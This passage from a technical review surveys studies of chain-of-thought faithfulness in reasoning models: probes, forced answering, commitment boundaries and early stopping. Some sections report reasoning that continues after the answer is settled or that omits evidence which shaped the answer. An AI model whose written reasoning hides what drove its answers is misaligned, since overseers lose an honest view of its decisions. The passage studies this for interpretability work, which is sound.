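If the answer is settled before the chain ends, a developer could save money by stopping the chain early. Boppana and colleagues stopped each chain once the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and used the probe's choice as the answer. In the main text of the paper's latest version, a 95 percent threshold saves 68 percent of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU, and an 80 percent threshold saves 50 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Both thresholds keep 97 percent of the original accuracy.

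The abstract, which is also on the conference website, still gives different figures, with savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond. On their project page, Boppana and colleagues report savings of 33 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy, using the stricter 95 percent threshold. For GPT-OSS, they report savings of 61 percent on MMLU, which keeps 95 percent of the accuracy, and 26 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which keeps 98 percent.

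The GPQA result is in some tension with DeepSeek-R1's performativity rate of 0.012. If a third of the tokens can be cut without any loss of accuracy, even the supposedly genuine chains contain a lot of text that the answer didn't need. On MMLU, accuracy falls slightly when the chains stop early, so some of the later reasoning was apparently still correcting mistakes.

### Step-by-step alignment in nine smaller models

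Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared states and text in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. At each step they used the logit lens to read off the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as committed if this was above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far, writing $c_t = 1$ if it had and $c_t = 0$ if not. Alignment is the share of the $T$ steps on which the two signals agree:

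$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[p_t > 0.3] = c_t\,\big]$$

Suppose that on the apple problem the lens detects 24 from the second line onwards, but the text first states it in the third. The two signals then disagree only on the second of the four lines, so alignment is 75 percent.

Across all models and benchmarks, the average was 61.9 percent. It was higher on GPQA-Diamond, at about 78 percent, which fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1's text and states change together on that benchmark. Results on other tasks ranged from 91 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on a symbolic logic benchmark to 4 percent for Qwen 2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task of finding a path through a network.

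The signals can disagree in either direction, so we can't conclude that 38 percent of the reasoning came after the model had its answer. A chain counts as having reached the answer even if it only lists the correct option. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the answer tended to appear in the text before it appeared in the lens output. Alignment there was about 90 percent for Qwen 2.5-7B and 32B but only 19 percent for the 14B model. A difference that large within one model family looks more like an effect of answer format than of reasoning. The method also does not detect when a model commits to a wrong answer.

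Li and colleagues classify 58 percent of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", meaning text that continues after the answer has stabilized. (These steps need not contain anything false, unlike the confabulations of Cox and colleagues.) Their formal criterion is broader. A step qualifies if the signals disagree and the probability hardly changes, which could also happen when the probability stays low while the answer is already in the text. This may be common, since about 85 percent of these steps came from chains in which the lens was not two or more steps ahead of the text. The narrower description does fit a subset of 1,704 steps that the researchers examined more closely, where the average probability was 0.85.

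### What the ablations add

To test whether the answer signal affects the output, Li and colleagues took the direction $\hat{d}$ that the output layer associates with the answer's token. They then subtracted a multiple of the state's component in that direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

The largest effect was in the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on ProsQA, where 55 percent of the answers (11 of 20) changed from right to wrong or the reverse. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on the same task, the highest share was 38 percent of 60 problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the share was never above 10 percent.

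The direction clearly matters on some tasks, but these figures probably overstate how much. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component. The researchers also tried 3, 5 and 10, which reverse it and make it up to nine times as large, and reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. At strength 5, one reply broke down into "Sallyumpusumpusumpus", and at strength 10 another contained only fragments of the answer. Some of the changed answers therefore came from a model that could no longer write properly.

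In two further tests, the researchers edited the text. In the first, they cut chains at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. The 7.8-point difference is hard to interpret because they had chosen the confabulated step with the highest answer probability. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, cutting at a confabulated step gave no higher accuracy than cutting nearby.

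The second test kept the chain at full length but replaced one step with text from another problem. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing one of the other steps lowered it by about 2 points. The difference supports the claim that the model makes little use of the confabulated steps. But 2 points is also a small loss, so most individual steps in these chains seem dispensable.

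ProsQA is hard to square with the idea that answers appear early only on easy tasks. The models almost never solved it without a chain but got more than 94 percent right with one. Yet in one example, the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 80 percent from the first step, and the trace continued for more than 30 further steps. Either the model solved most of the problem in the first step, or a high probability for the answer's token doesn't mean that the model has solved the problem. Li and colleagues also report that alignment is lower where chains help most, with a correlation of −0.42, but without ProsQA the correlation is +0.09.

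### What "performative" leaves open

Boppana and colleagues use the word to mean only that the text and the internal state don't match. They say they aren't accusing the models of deception, though the word suggests pretence. Such a mismatch can happen in several ordinary ways.

One is verbosity. Training rewards a correct final answer, and nothing in that reward encourages the model to stop once it has one. Length alone may not be the whole problem, though. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained a distilled 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. When they penalized long chains, the chains became shorter, but the share that a probe flagged as continuing past the answer rose from 27 to 37 percent. When they instead withheld the reward from flagged chains, the share fell to 8 percent. (The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so the penalty may have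 made no real difference.)

The model may also be checking its answer. On their project page, Boppana and colleagues concede that it can be rational to keep reasoning while confident, if accuracy is all that matters. A check that confirms the answer doesn't change the probe's reading, so a flat reading can't distinguish checking from padding. Li and colleagues argue that the model wasn't checking, because its answer never changed during the confabulated steps they examined. But they chose those steps because the answer's probability barely changed, so they would have excluded any check that changed the answer.

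A third possibility is that both models delayed reporting their answers because the prompt was to analyse the question step by step and then give the answer. A model that follows this instruction will discuss the options before naming one, even if it favoured that option from the start. The text would then be a poor guide to when the model settled on the answer, but it might still give the right reasons for it.

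Parekh and Goyal distinguish three kinds of faithfulness. Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the text continues after the answer is available, logical faithfulness whether the stated reasons support the answer, and causal faithfulness whether the written steps contributed to it. The performativity rate and Li's alignment score both concern timing and don't measure whether a proof is valid, so even a valid proof can be performative if it continues after the answer is available.

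A more worrying gap, which verbosity can't explain, occurs when the reasoning text leaves out evidence that influenced the answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts of their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. In 23 percent of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change to reflect it. A probe tracked the changes in the forecast much better than the text did, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.22.

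Different tests for performative reasoning can also give different results. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measured how probable a model's final answer was after each tenth of its chain. The probability rose towards the end in nearly all the models, which the paper presents as evidence that they use their reasoning. But the probability is averaged over many questions, so it would also rise if half the answers were settled at the start and half near the end. To find out whether the later text affects the answer to a given question, researchers have to change or remove that text, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does.

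## The point after which further reasoning changes little

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena and colleagues (2026) cut and alter chains of thought to see which parts affect the answer. They conclude that the model usually commits to its answer at one step, often well before the end of the chain. They call this step the commitment boundary and describe the reasoning after it as epiphenomenal, meaning a by-product with no effect on the answer.

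The tests cover the open-weight reasoning models GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The questions come from MATH-500, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

The researchers apply forced answering after every sentence. They record the forced answer and how likely the model is to give the answer it eventually reached with the full chain. If $X_i$ is the text up to sentence $i$ and $a$ is the first token of that eventual answer, the model's confidence is:

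$$p_i = P(a \mid X_i)$$

The boundary is the sentence with the largest single jump in confidence, after which the final answer stays stable:

$$i^* = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Steps from the boundary onwards are labelled "final-guess". An earlier step is a "mid-guess" if the model gives some other answer with reasonable confidence, and a "no-guess" if it gives no usable answer or only a weak one. The threshold between these two labels depends on the model's confidence with no chain, $p_0$, and with the full chain, $p_n$:

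$$\tau = p_0 + \alpha\,(p_n - p_0)$$

The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7. Here is how the method might work on the apple problem, with invented numbers:

| Chain cut after | Forced answer | Probability of that answer | Probability of 24 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | No-guess |
| 4 × 15 = 60 apples packed. | 30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Mid-guess |
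| 60 − 12 = 48 apples left. | 24 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Final-guess (boundary) |
| 48 ÷ 2 = 24 apples per shop. | 24 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Final-guess |
| Wait, did I remove the bruised ones? | 24 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Final-guess |
| Yes, so the answer is 24. | 24 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Final-guess |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.52, so 30 counts as a mid-guess and 15 does not. The largest jump, from 0.10 to 0.85, comes at the second sentence. In this example, the model commits one sentence before it writes 24.

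Tracking only an answer's first token can mislead, because different answers, such as 49 and 420, may both begin with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues discard chains with such collisions. On AIME 2025, more than half of Gemma 4's 90 chains had a collision, because the model often writes its final answer as an equation, such as "21 + 56 − 7 = 70".

Another filter, with a larger effect on what the results mean, removes every question that the model answers correctly without reasoning. The results therefore describe only chains that improved on the direct answer. Including the removed questions would probably move the average boundary earlier, because the model may have had its answer to those from the start.

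### Where the boundary falls

Gemma 4's answer stabilizes 13 to 23 percent of the way through the chain, measured in tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B's stabilizes 43 to 68 percent of the way through. In the most extreme case, 87 percent of the reasoning comes after that point.

These percentages don't show that Gemma 4 solves problems faster. A model that spends a long time checking its answer will reach the boundary early relative to the length of its chain, even if getting there took many tokens.

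Scalena and colleagues find that the position depends more on the model than on how hard the task is. That seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that performative reasoning is much more common on easy questions. The filter may explain the difference, because it removes the questions that a model can answer immediately.

A model's answer often changes before the boundary, so the text there is not just a justification of an answer fixed at the outset. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B gave at least one other answer before the boundary in 89 percent of 4,366 chains, or 41 percent if only confident guesses count. Chains with more such guesses were also longer, with a median of 252 tokens for those with none and 893 for those with four or more. On ZebraLogic, confident wrong guesses were common in all three models.

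Words like "wait" and "but" are about as common after the boundary as before it. In Qwen3-14B, roughly 12 percent of sentences begin with "but" both before and after the boundary. Boppana and colleagues found fewer expressions of doubt in chains where the probe was confident throughout. Both results make sense if these words reflect how hard the question is for the model overall, more than whether its answer is still changing.

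### Altering the numbers on either side

Part of the claim about later steps follows from the definition. The researchers place the boundary in hindsight, at a point after which the answer stays stable, so the steps that follow can't have changed it. Altering the text is a more independent test. Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers either before or after the boundary and checked how often the model kept its answer:

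| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, earlier part altered | Answer kept, later part altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The part of the chain before the boundary clearly matters more. For Gemma 4 the difference may be even larger than it looks, because most of the chain comes after the boundary, so half the numbers after it are probably far more numbers than half of those before it.

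But "epiphenomenal" is too strong a word for the later steps. When half the numbers in that part were wrong, the model changed its answer in 28 percent of runs. Errors in the later steps can therefore change the answer even when the model would give the same answer without those steps.

Scalena and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section, where they note that their method measures only the effect on a forced answer. The later steps might still help the model judge how confident to be, or help it answer follow-up questions.

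### Does the boundary mark a computation or a statement?

A jump in confidence could mean that the model has just worked out the answer. It could also mean that the chain has just stated it, leaving the model only to copy. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They cut chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B immediately after a sentence that proposed an answer, then let the model finish. It gave that same answer more than 99.5 percent of the time. (They used only chains that ended correctly and proposed the right answer more than six times.)

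A sentence such as "So each shop gets 24" could therefore produce a boundary by itself. Scalena and colleagues work with whole sentences and acknowledge that a model may commit partway through one. If the model calculates and states the answer in the same boundary sentence, the method can't separate the two.

The number test may have the problem Garcia identified with where the answer appears, because some of the altered numbers on either side of the boundary could be statements of the answer. If the test altered repetitions of the answer after the boundary, that could explain many of the changes in the 28 percent of runs. Altering the calculations but leaving every statement of the answer intact would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

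### Answers that never change

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also force an answer after every sentence, but they keep the questions that a model can answer without reasoning. They look for the last point at which the forced answer $A_i$ differs from the next one:

$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

In the invented example, the last change is from 30 to 24, which puts the switch at the same sentence as the commitment boundary.

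Their headline result is for Qwen3-4B. Its answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. These averages cover four very different tasks:

| Task | Queries where the answer ever changed | Queries with a lasting change | Tokens after the last lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41% | 33% | 867 |
| Numeric answers | 81% | 77% | 1,193 |
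| Writing a search query | 47% | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 1% | 856 |

A lasting change is one that persists for several sentences. The 32 percent figure appears to count only lasting changes, since including brief ones would raise it to about 37 percent.

The overall result depends strongly on the mix of tasks. Reasoning changed the answer about four times in five on mathematics problems with numeric answers, which fits the arithmetic results, but the model almost never changed its choice of tool. Wang, Zeng and colleagues had already found in *Chain-of-Probe* (2025) that a chain of thought is more often unnecessary on tasks that take fewer reasoning steps.

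The 760-token average is also less reliable than it looks. It matches the unweighted mean of the figures for the four tasks, which seem to include only queries where the answer changed. For the tool-choice task, that would be about 12 of 1,000 queries, yet they get a quarter of the weight in the average.

A stable answer can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, the model's answer did not lastingly change on 49 percent of questions, although accuracy was only 5 percent. On most of those questions, the model must have started with a wrong answer or no usable answer, and its reasoning never led to the right one.

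### Letting the model continue

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, test whether an answer can be recovered from a partial chain of thought. They cut the chain short and let the model continue freely eight times. For most of the models, the answer counts as recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations reach the correct answer. The experiments don't require access to internal states. They cover GPT-OSS 120B and two sizes of Qwen3, each with its thinking mode on and off.

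By this measure, 52 to 88 percent of the tokens come after the answer is recoverable. The percentage is highest for programming problems, where much of the text may be code written out after the approach is clear.

Forced answers are much less accurate. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode, 70 percent of MATH-500 answers were recoverable after a tenth of the chain, but only 34 percent of forced answers were correct. In one problem, the model had to apply $f(x) = 2^x$ four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications.

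(The abstract gives the failure rate of forced answers as 42 percent of the recoverable cases. That seems to be 208 failures divided by all 500 problems. If 350 problems were recoverable, the rate is about 59 percent.)

Wang and Zhu's own controls suggest that the model had not yet worked out the answer but could still do so. This explanation is simpler than their conclusion that models "know" the answer before they can state it. Continuations from the first tenth of the chain averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original chain, so the model was redoing roughly the whole solution.

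On the MATH-500 problems that the 32-billion-parameter model could solve, starting over worked almost as well as continuing from the first tenth of the chain. A majority vote over eight new attempts was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the continuations. So recoverability at that point mostly measures whether the model can solve the problem at all. On GPQA-Diamond, the chain helped more as it grew. For GPT-OSS 120B, the advantage over starting again rose from 3.4 points after a tenth of the chain to 8.8 points halfway through.

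### Answers lost along the way

Further reasoning can also make an answer worse. Wang and Zhu find that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached the correct answer and later replaced it with a wrong one on 29 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, or about 6 percent.

Stopping early and taking a majority vote over the continuations corrected these errors and raised accuracy from 75.6 to 81.4 percent. This figure may overstate the gain in practice, because the paper's formula stops the model when enough continuations are correct. A real system could check only whether the continuations agree, not whether they are correct.

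Scalena and colleagues would not have detected this kind of loss, because they kept only chains that improved on the direct answer, and their boundary tracks the model's final answer. In a chain that replaces 24 with 27, the boundary would mark where the model commits to 27.

Addition is an even clearer case. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports results for 100 sums with two- or four-digit numbers. At an early training stage, Olmo 3 7B got 99 right when it answered immediately, but only 90 when it wrote out a chain of thought first. When forced to answer two thirds of the way through the chain, it was right only 19 percent of the time, which matches the mid-chain drop described earlier.

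A method that looks for the last change would place the boundary in the final third of many of these chains, even though the model could have answered before writing anything. A late boundary therefore doesn't prove that the model needed all the earlier text.

### The reasoning horizon

A similar idea with a different measurement comes from Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They introduce an error into one step, delete everything after it and measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakens. The preference $D$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and its best competitor, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. If $D_k$ is the preference after an error at step $k$, the percentage loss is:

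$$\text{loss}(k) = \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_k}{|D_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

The reasoning horizon is the step, other than the first, where the average loss is greatest. Ye and colleagues report that it consistently falls 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain and suggest that the remaining steps could be cut. Their table of results is less consistent:

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
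|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine results fall between 70 and 85 percent. In two models, the horizon on the logic task is the last step, so no later steps can be cut.

The design also makes the horizon hard to interpret. If an error in the third step of the apple problem hardly weakens the model's preference for 24, the model may not be using that step, or it may have computed 24 from the 48 in the second step. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing single steps without deleting the rest.

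Gemma 2 9B solved 99 percent of the logic problems, but its preference for the correct answer grew by about half when the researchers damaged and shortened the chain. For that model and task, the intact chain seems to have weakened the preference for the correct answer. All three models are small and older than the reasoning models in the other studies, so the results may not apply to those newer models.

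### Checks that usually change nothing

A check can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90 times in 100, and checking corrects 3 of the 10 mistakes without changing any correct answers. The check changes nothing in 97 cases, but it removes nearly a third of the errors.

Results from real models are somewhat similar. Kang and colleagues examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They counted the text between one proposed answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections ended with the same answer or with another correct one, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Even so, the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

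Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first proposed answer shows what those few corrections may be worth:

| Benchmark | Error rate, full chain | Error rate, stopped at first answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 5.6% | 49% |
| AIME 2024 | 17.9% | 22.1% | 29% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 35.0% | 23% |

The 3-point loss on MATH-500 more than doubles the number of errors. Some of these errors may have occurred because the small model that detected proposed answers stopped the chain too soon.

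Studies differ on whether checking helps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers when it checked its work after answering, and all five corrections were to formatting.

The two boundary studies also tested stopping chains early, using probes that predict whether the answer has stabilized. On MATH-500, the probe of Scalena and colleagues cut 26 percent of GPT-OSS 20B's tokens while keeping 98 percent of its accuracy. On ZebraLogic, it cut only 6 percent of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent. The boundary is easy to locate once the chain is finished, but a probe has to predict whether later reasoning will change the current answer.

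Datta and colleagues found that accuracy can drop suddenly as reasoning is cut shorter. On numeric problems, stopping Qwen3-4B early enough to save 836 tokens lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while saving 1,179 tokens lowered it by 21 points.

Identifying which questions need more checking is also difficult. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from the question alone, and let the model continue to a third proposed answer when the classifier recommended it. This reduced the average loss of accuracy from 3.8 to 2.9 points, so most of the loss remained.

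## Whether a readable answer is a decision

Much of the evidence for early commitment comes from probes that predict the final answer from a model's internal states. But just before a model writes a name, its state has to contain whatever it needs to write that name, so a probe that finds an answer there may only be detecting the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this possibility in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* and concluded that a readable answer isn't, by itself, evidence that the model has decided.

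### The next name and the final answer

Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which the model must choose between several candidates. Here is an invented puzzle of a similar kind. One of five boxes, Amber, Birch, Coral, Dune and Ember, holds a key, and the right box is both heavy and locked. The model writes:

- Birch is heavy but not locked, so it isn't Birch.
- Coral is heavy and locked.
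- Answer: Coral.

Just before the model writes "Birch", its state must support writing that word. If the model has already settled on Coral, the state might also contain that choice. Han and colleagues therefore trained two probes at the same position, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer.

In the main test, they took one position per puzzle, just before the first wrong candidate and before any mention of the right one. They kept only chains that ended correctly. Each probe gives candidate $k$ a score by comparing the internal state $x$ with the model's own representation $a_k$ of that candidate:

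$$s_k = (Ux)^\top (V a_k)$$

The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each side to four numbers, which leaves the probe little room to solve the puzzle itself.

The two probes have different chance levels. Guessing among all the candidates would give the final answer 18.6 percent of the time on average. The next candidate named is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had only learned to exclude the right answer would reach 23.4 percent. The emission gap subtracts these baselines before comparing the probes. For Qwen3.5-4B, it is:

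$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 \approx 0.70$$

The probe for the next name was almost always right, and the probe for the final answer was barely better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, as did Qwen3.5-4B on logical deduction puzzles from a public benchmark:

| Model and task | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.70 |
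| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.51 |

The third row is weaker evidence. Only 61 of the deduction chains had a suitable position before the right answer appeared, so the researchers instead used a larger set that includes later positions.

In DecisionDepth, the final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 39 percent at four tokens before the answer and 86 percent at one token before, then fell to 39 percent two tokens after. If the probe had been reading a lasting decision, its accuracy would probably not have fallen so quickly.

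One objection is that these states come from the last layer, which has to predict the next token. Han and colleagues repeated the Qwen test at four earlier layers. At layer 16 of 32, neither the next name nor the final answer was readable. From layer 20 onwards, the next name was readable more than 90 percent of the time, while accuracy for the final answer stayed near chance.

### Planting an answer for the probe to find

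The probe for the final answer might have failed because it was too weak. To check, the researchers added the right candidate's representation to each state at different strengths and retrained the probe. Its accuracy on DecisionDepth was:

| Strength of the planted answer | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.5% | 86.7% |
| One tenth | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| About one thirtieth | 24.9% | 21.7% |
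| Nothing planted | 22.1% | 24.0% |

The probe can clearly detect an answer of this form, even at a tenth of full strength. If the models store their final answer in the same way, the natural signal must be weak. But this control can't rule out that a model stores it in a different direction. On the logical deduction puzzles, the probe missed the one-tenth signal, so its failure to find the answer there is weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

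There may also be a small real signal on DecisionDepth. In a larger set of 883 positions, including some after the model had named the answer, Qwen's final answer was readable 23.2 percent of the time, against a chance level of 18.7 percent. This 4.5-point excess is statistically significant but only slightly larger than the 3.5-point excess in the main set of 353 positions, which may have been too small to confirm the signal.

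### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues then found a case where the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU in thinking mode and used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. Here they defined the next mention as the first option letter in the following 64 tokens. They tested every position where this letter differed from the model's final answer.

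Across 467 questions, the probe for the next mention was 23 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the final answer was 63 points more accurate. The difference between the two probes was almost the same at a second layer.

Part of this contrast comes from the targets. The final answer is the same throughout a chain, while the next letter keeps changing, so it is harder to predict. But follow-up checks suggest that the probe really was reading the model's final answer:

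- Before the chain had mentioned any option letter, the probe was already 40 points better than the baseline.
- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent of the time.
- Repeating the last letter mentioned would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

The result supports Boppana and colleagues' finding of early answers on similar questions and shows that the DecisionDepth pattern isn't a general rule. Cox and colleagues' probe is also less exposed to this problem because it reads the state before the reasoning begins, when the next word is unlikely to be "yes" or "no".

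Han and colleagues couldn't establish what reverses the order, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed at once. They tried to test two models on both tasks with the same method, but the next-mention probes didn't train reliably on DecisionDepth. They rightly attribute this to the probes and don't conclude that the information was missing.

The choice of model alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Qwen3.5-4B strongly favoured the next name on DecisionDepth, but in an exploratory run on MMLU it favoured the final answer by 36 points at one layer. The second layer's result included a probe that had failed to train.

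### Steering and swapping the states

To test whether the model uses what the probes detected, Han and colleagues tried steering the states towards a different candidate. As a check on the method, they first steered at the point where the model writes its answer. This changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

They then replaced the whole state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. In the box puzzle, this would mean copying the state before "Dune" to the position before "Birch". The model then wrote the other candidate's name 70 percent of the time, versus 9 percent when the copied state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, versus 0.3 percent with no swap.

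This suggests that the state before a name controls the next word but not the decision. But the researchers call the test exploratory, and they did not decide in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as no effect. They also point out that the effect on the next word is nearly inevitable, since the copied state has to contain what the model needs to write the next name.

### Readable, available on request and lasting

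Even when a probe finds the final answer, the model might not give that answer if asked, or might later change it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) measured these properties separately for Olmo 3 7B on addition problems.

At the end of the question, linear probes correctly predicted whether a column would receive a carry 71 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common case. For the digits of the result, the probes did no better than the baseline, scoring 23 percent against 25 percent.

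On a separate set of 100 two- and four-digit sums, the model got 98 or 99 right when it answered immediately, depending on the training stage. A model can evidently give an answer that a linear probe doesn't find, perhaps because the model works out the digits only as it writes them.

Dalton gave partial chains for four- and six-digit sums to three training stages of the model and forced an answer at many points. Few early answers lasted, because of the mid-chain drop described earlier. In any group, at most 19 percent of the trajectories were correct from the halfway point on, and at most 44 percent were correct from 80 percent of the way through.

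Dalton also found no sign that the model used the carry information in the form the probes detected. Pushing a state along the carry direction didn't make the model more likely to give the answer that a different carry would produce.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, track the model's preference without a trained probe. At every token before the verdict, they compare how probable the model finds each possible verdict:

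$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

They count the model as committed once $\delta$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, a confidence of about 88 percent, and keeps favouring it until the verdict appears. Qwen3-4B answered simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, in a fixed format with the verdict on the last line. On average, it committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. It also committed early in eight cases where the verdict was wrong, so the measure follows the model's answer rather than the correct one.

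Like the commitment boundary, this definition can be applied only in hindsight. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred action changed six times on average before the model committed. Even when the model gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, there was a 9 percent chance of at least one more switch.

### Predicting whether the model will be right

Other probes predict whether the final answer will be correct. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear probes on 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict with an AUC of 0.84 whether the model would succeed. David presents this as a sign of how early a model commits to an outcome.

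But predicting success doesn't require the model to have an answer. An experienced teacher can often tell that a student will fail a hard problem without knowing what the student will write. In David's data, Qwen3-8B solved 85 percent of the easy problems and 32 percent of the hard ones, so a probe that only detected difficulty would predict success quite well. Within each group the AUC was lower, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones.

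The length limit may also have helped the probe. The models could write at most 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached that limit unfinished. If David marked unfinished solutions as wrong, they could account for most of the roughly 620 failures. The probe might then have mainly predicted which solutions would be long.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separated difficulty from the progress of a particular attempt. The AUC comes from comparing successful attempts with failed ones. If $\lambda$ is the share of these pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then:

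$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, $\lambda$ is zero. Every comparison is then between different problems, so the score can't show whether the probe detects anything about how the attempt is going.

Bulut closely reconstructed David's test using a public dataset in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. The pooled AUC was 0.849, almost the same as David's. When attempts were compared only with others at the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the same probe's AUC was 0.496, no better than chance, so it was apparently detecting hard problems.

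On three of the 22 problems, probes trained separately for each problem could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones after four tokens. On two of these problems, the failed attempts were much shorter, as if the model had answered without reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that early states can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, although they add little across questions once difficulty is known.

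None of this shows when a model settles on an answer. On the apple problem, a correctness probe might predict success from the first token because the sum is easy, even if the model hasn't yet computed 24.

### Forced answering is also a reading test

Forced answering is also a consumption-time test, applied to an unfinished chain. The model gives its answer directly, which seems to avoid the problems of probes, but it produces that answer by reading the question and the partial chain. If the chain already states the answer, the model can copy it.

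If the model is forced to answer after the second step of the apple problem and gives 24, it could do the last division without writing it out. After the third step, the text already contains "48 ÷ 2 = 24", so the model may only be copying the answer.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, show how much this can matter. They split chains from three reasoning models into ten parts and gave longer and longer portions to four weaker models. The weaker models either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first. The researchers then checked whether the first correct answer came before or after the chain had stated it:

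| Task | First correct forced answer came before the chain stated the answer | First correct answer after further reasoning came before the chain stated it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 5.5% | 88% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 40% | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 64% | |

(The figures cover chains that ended correctly and readers that were right at least once.)

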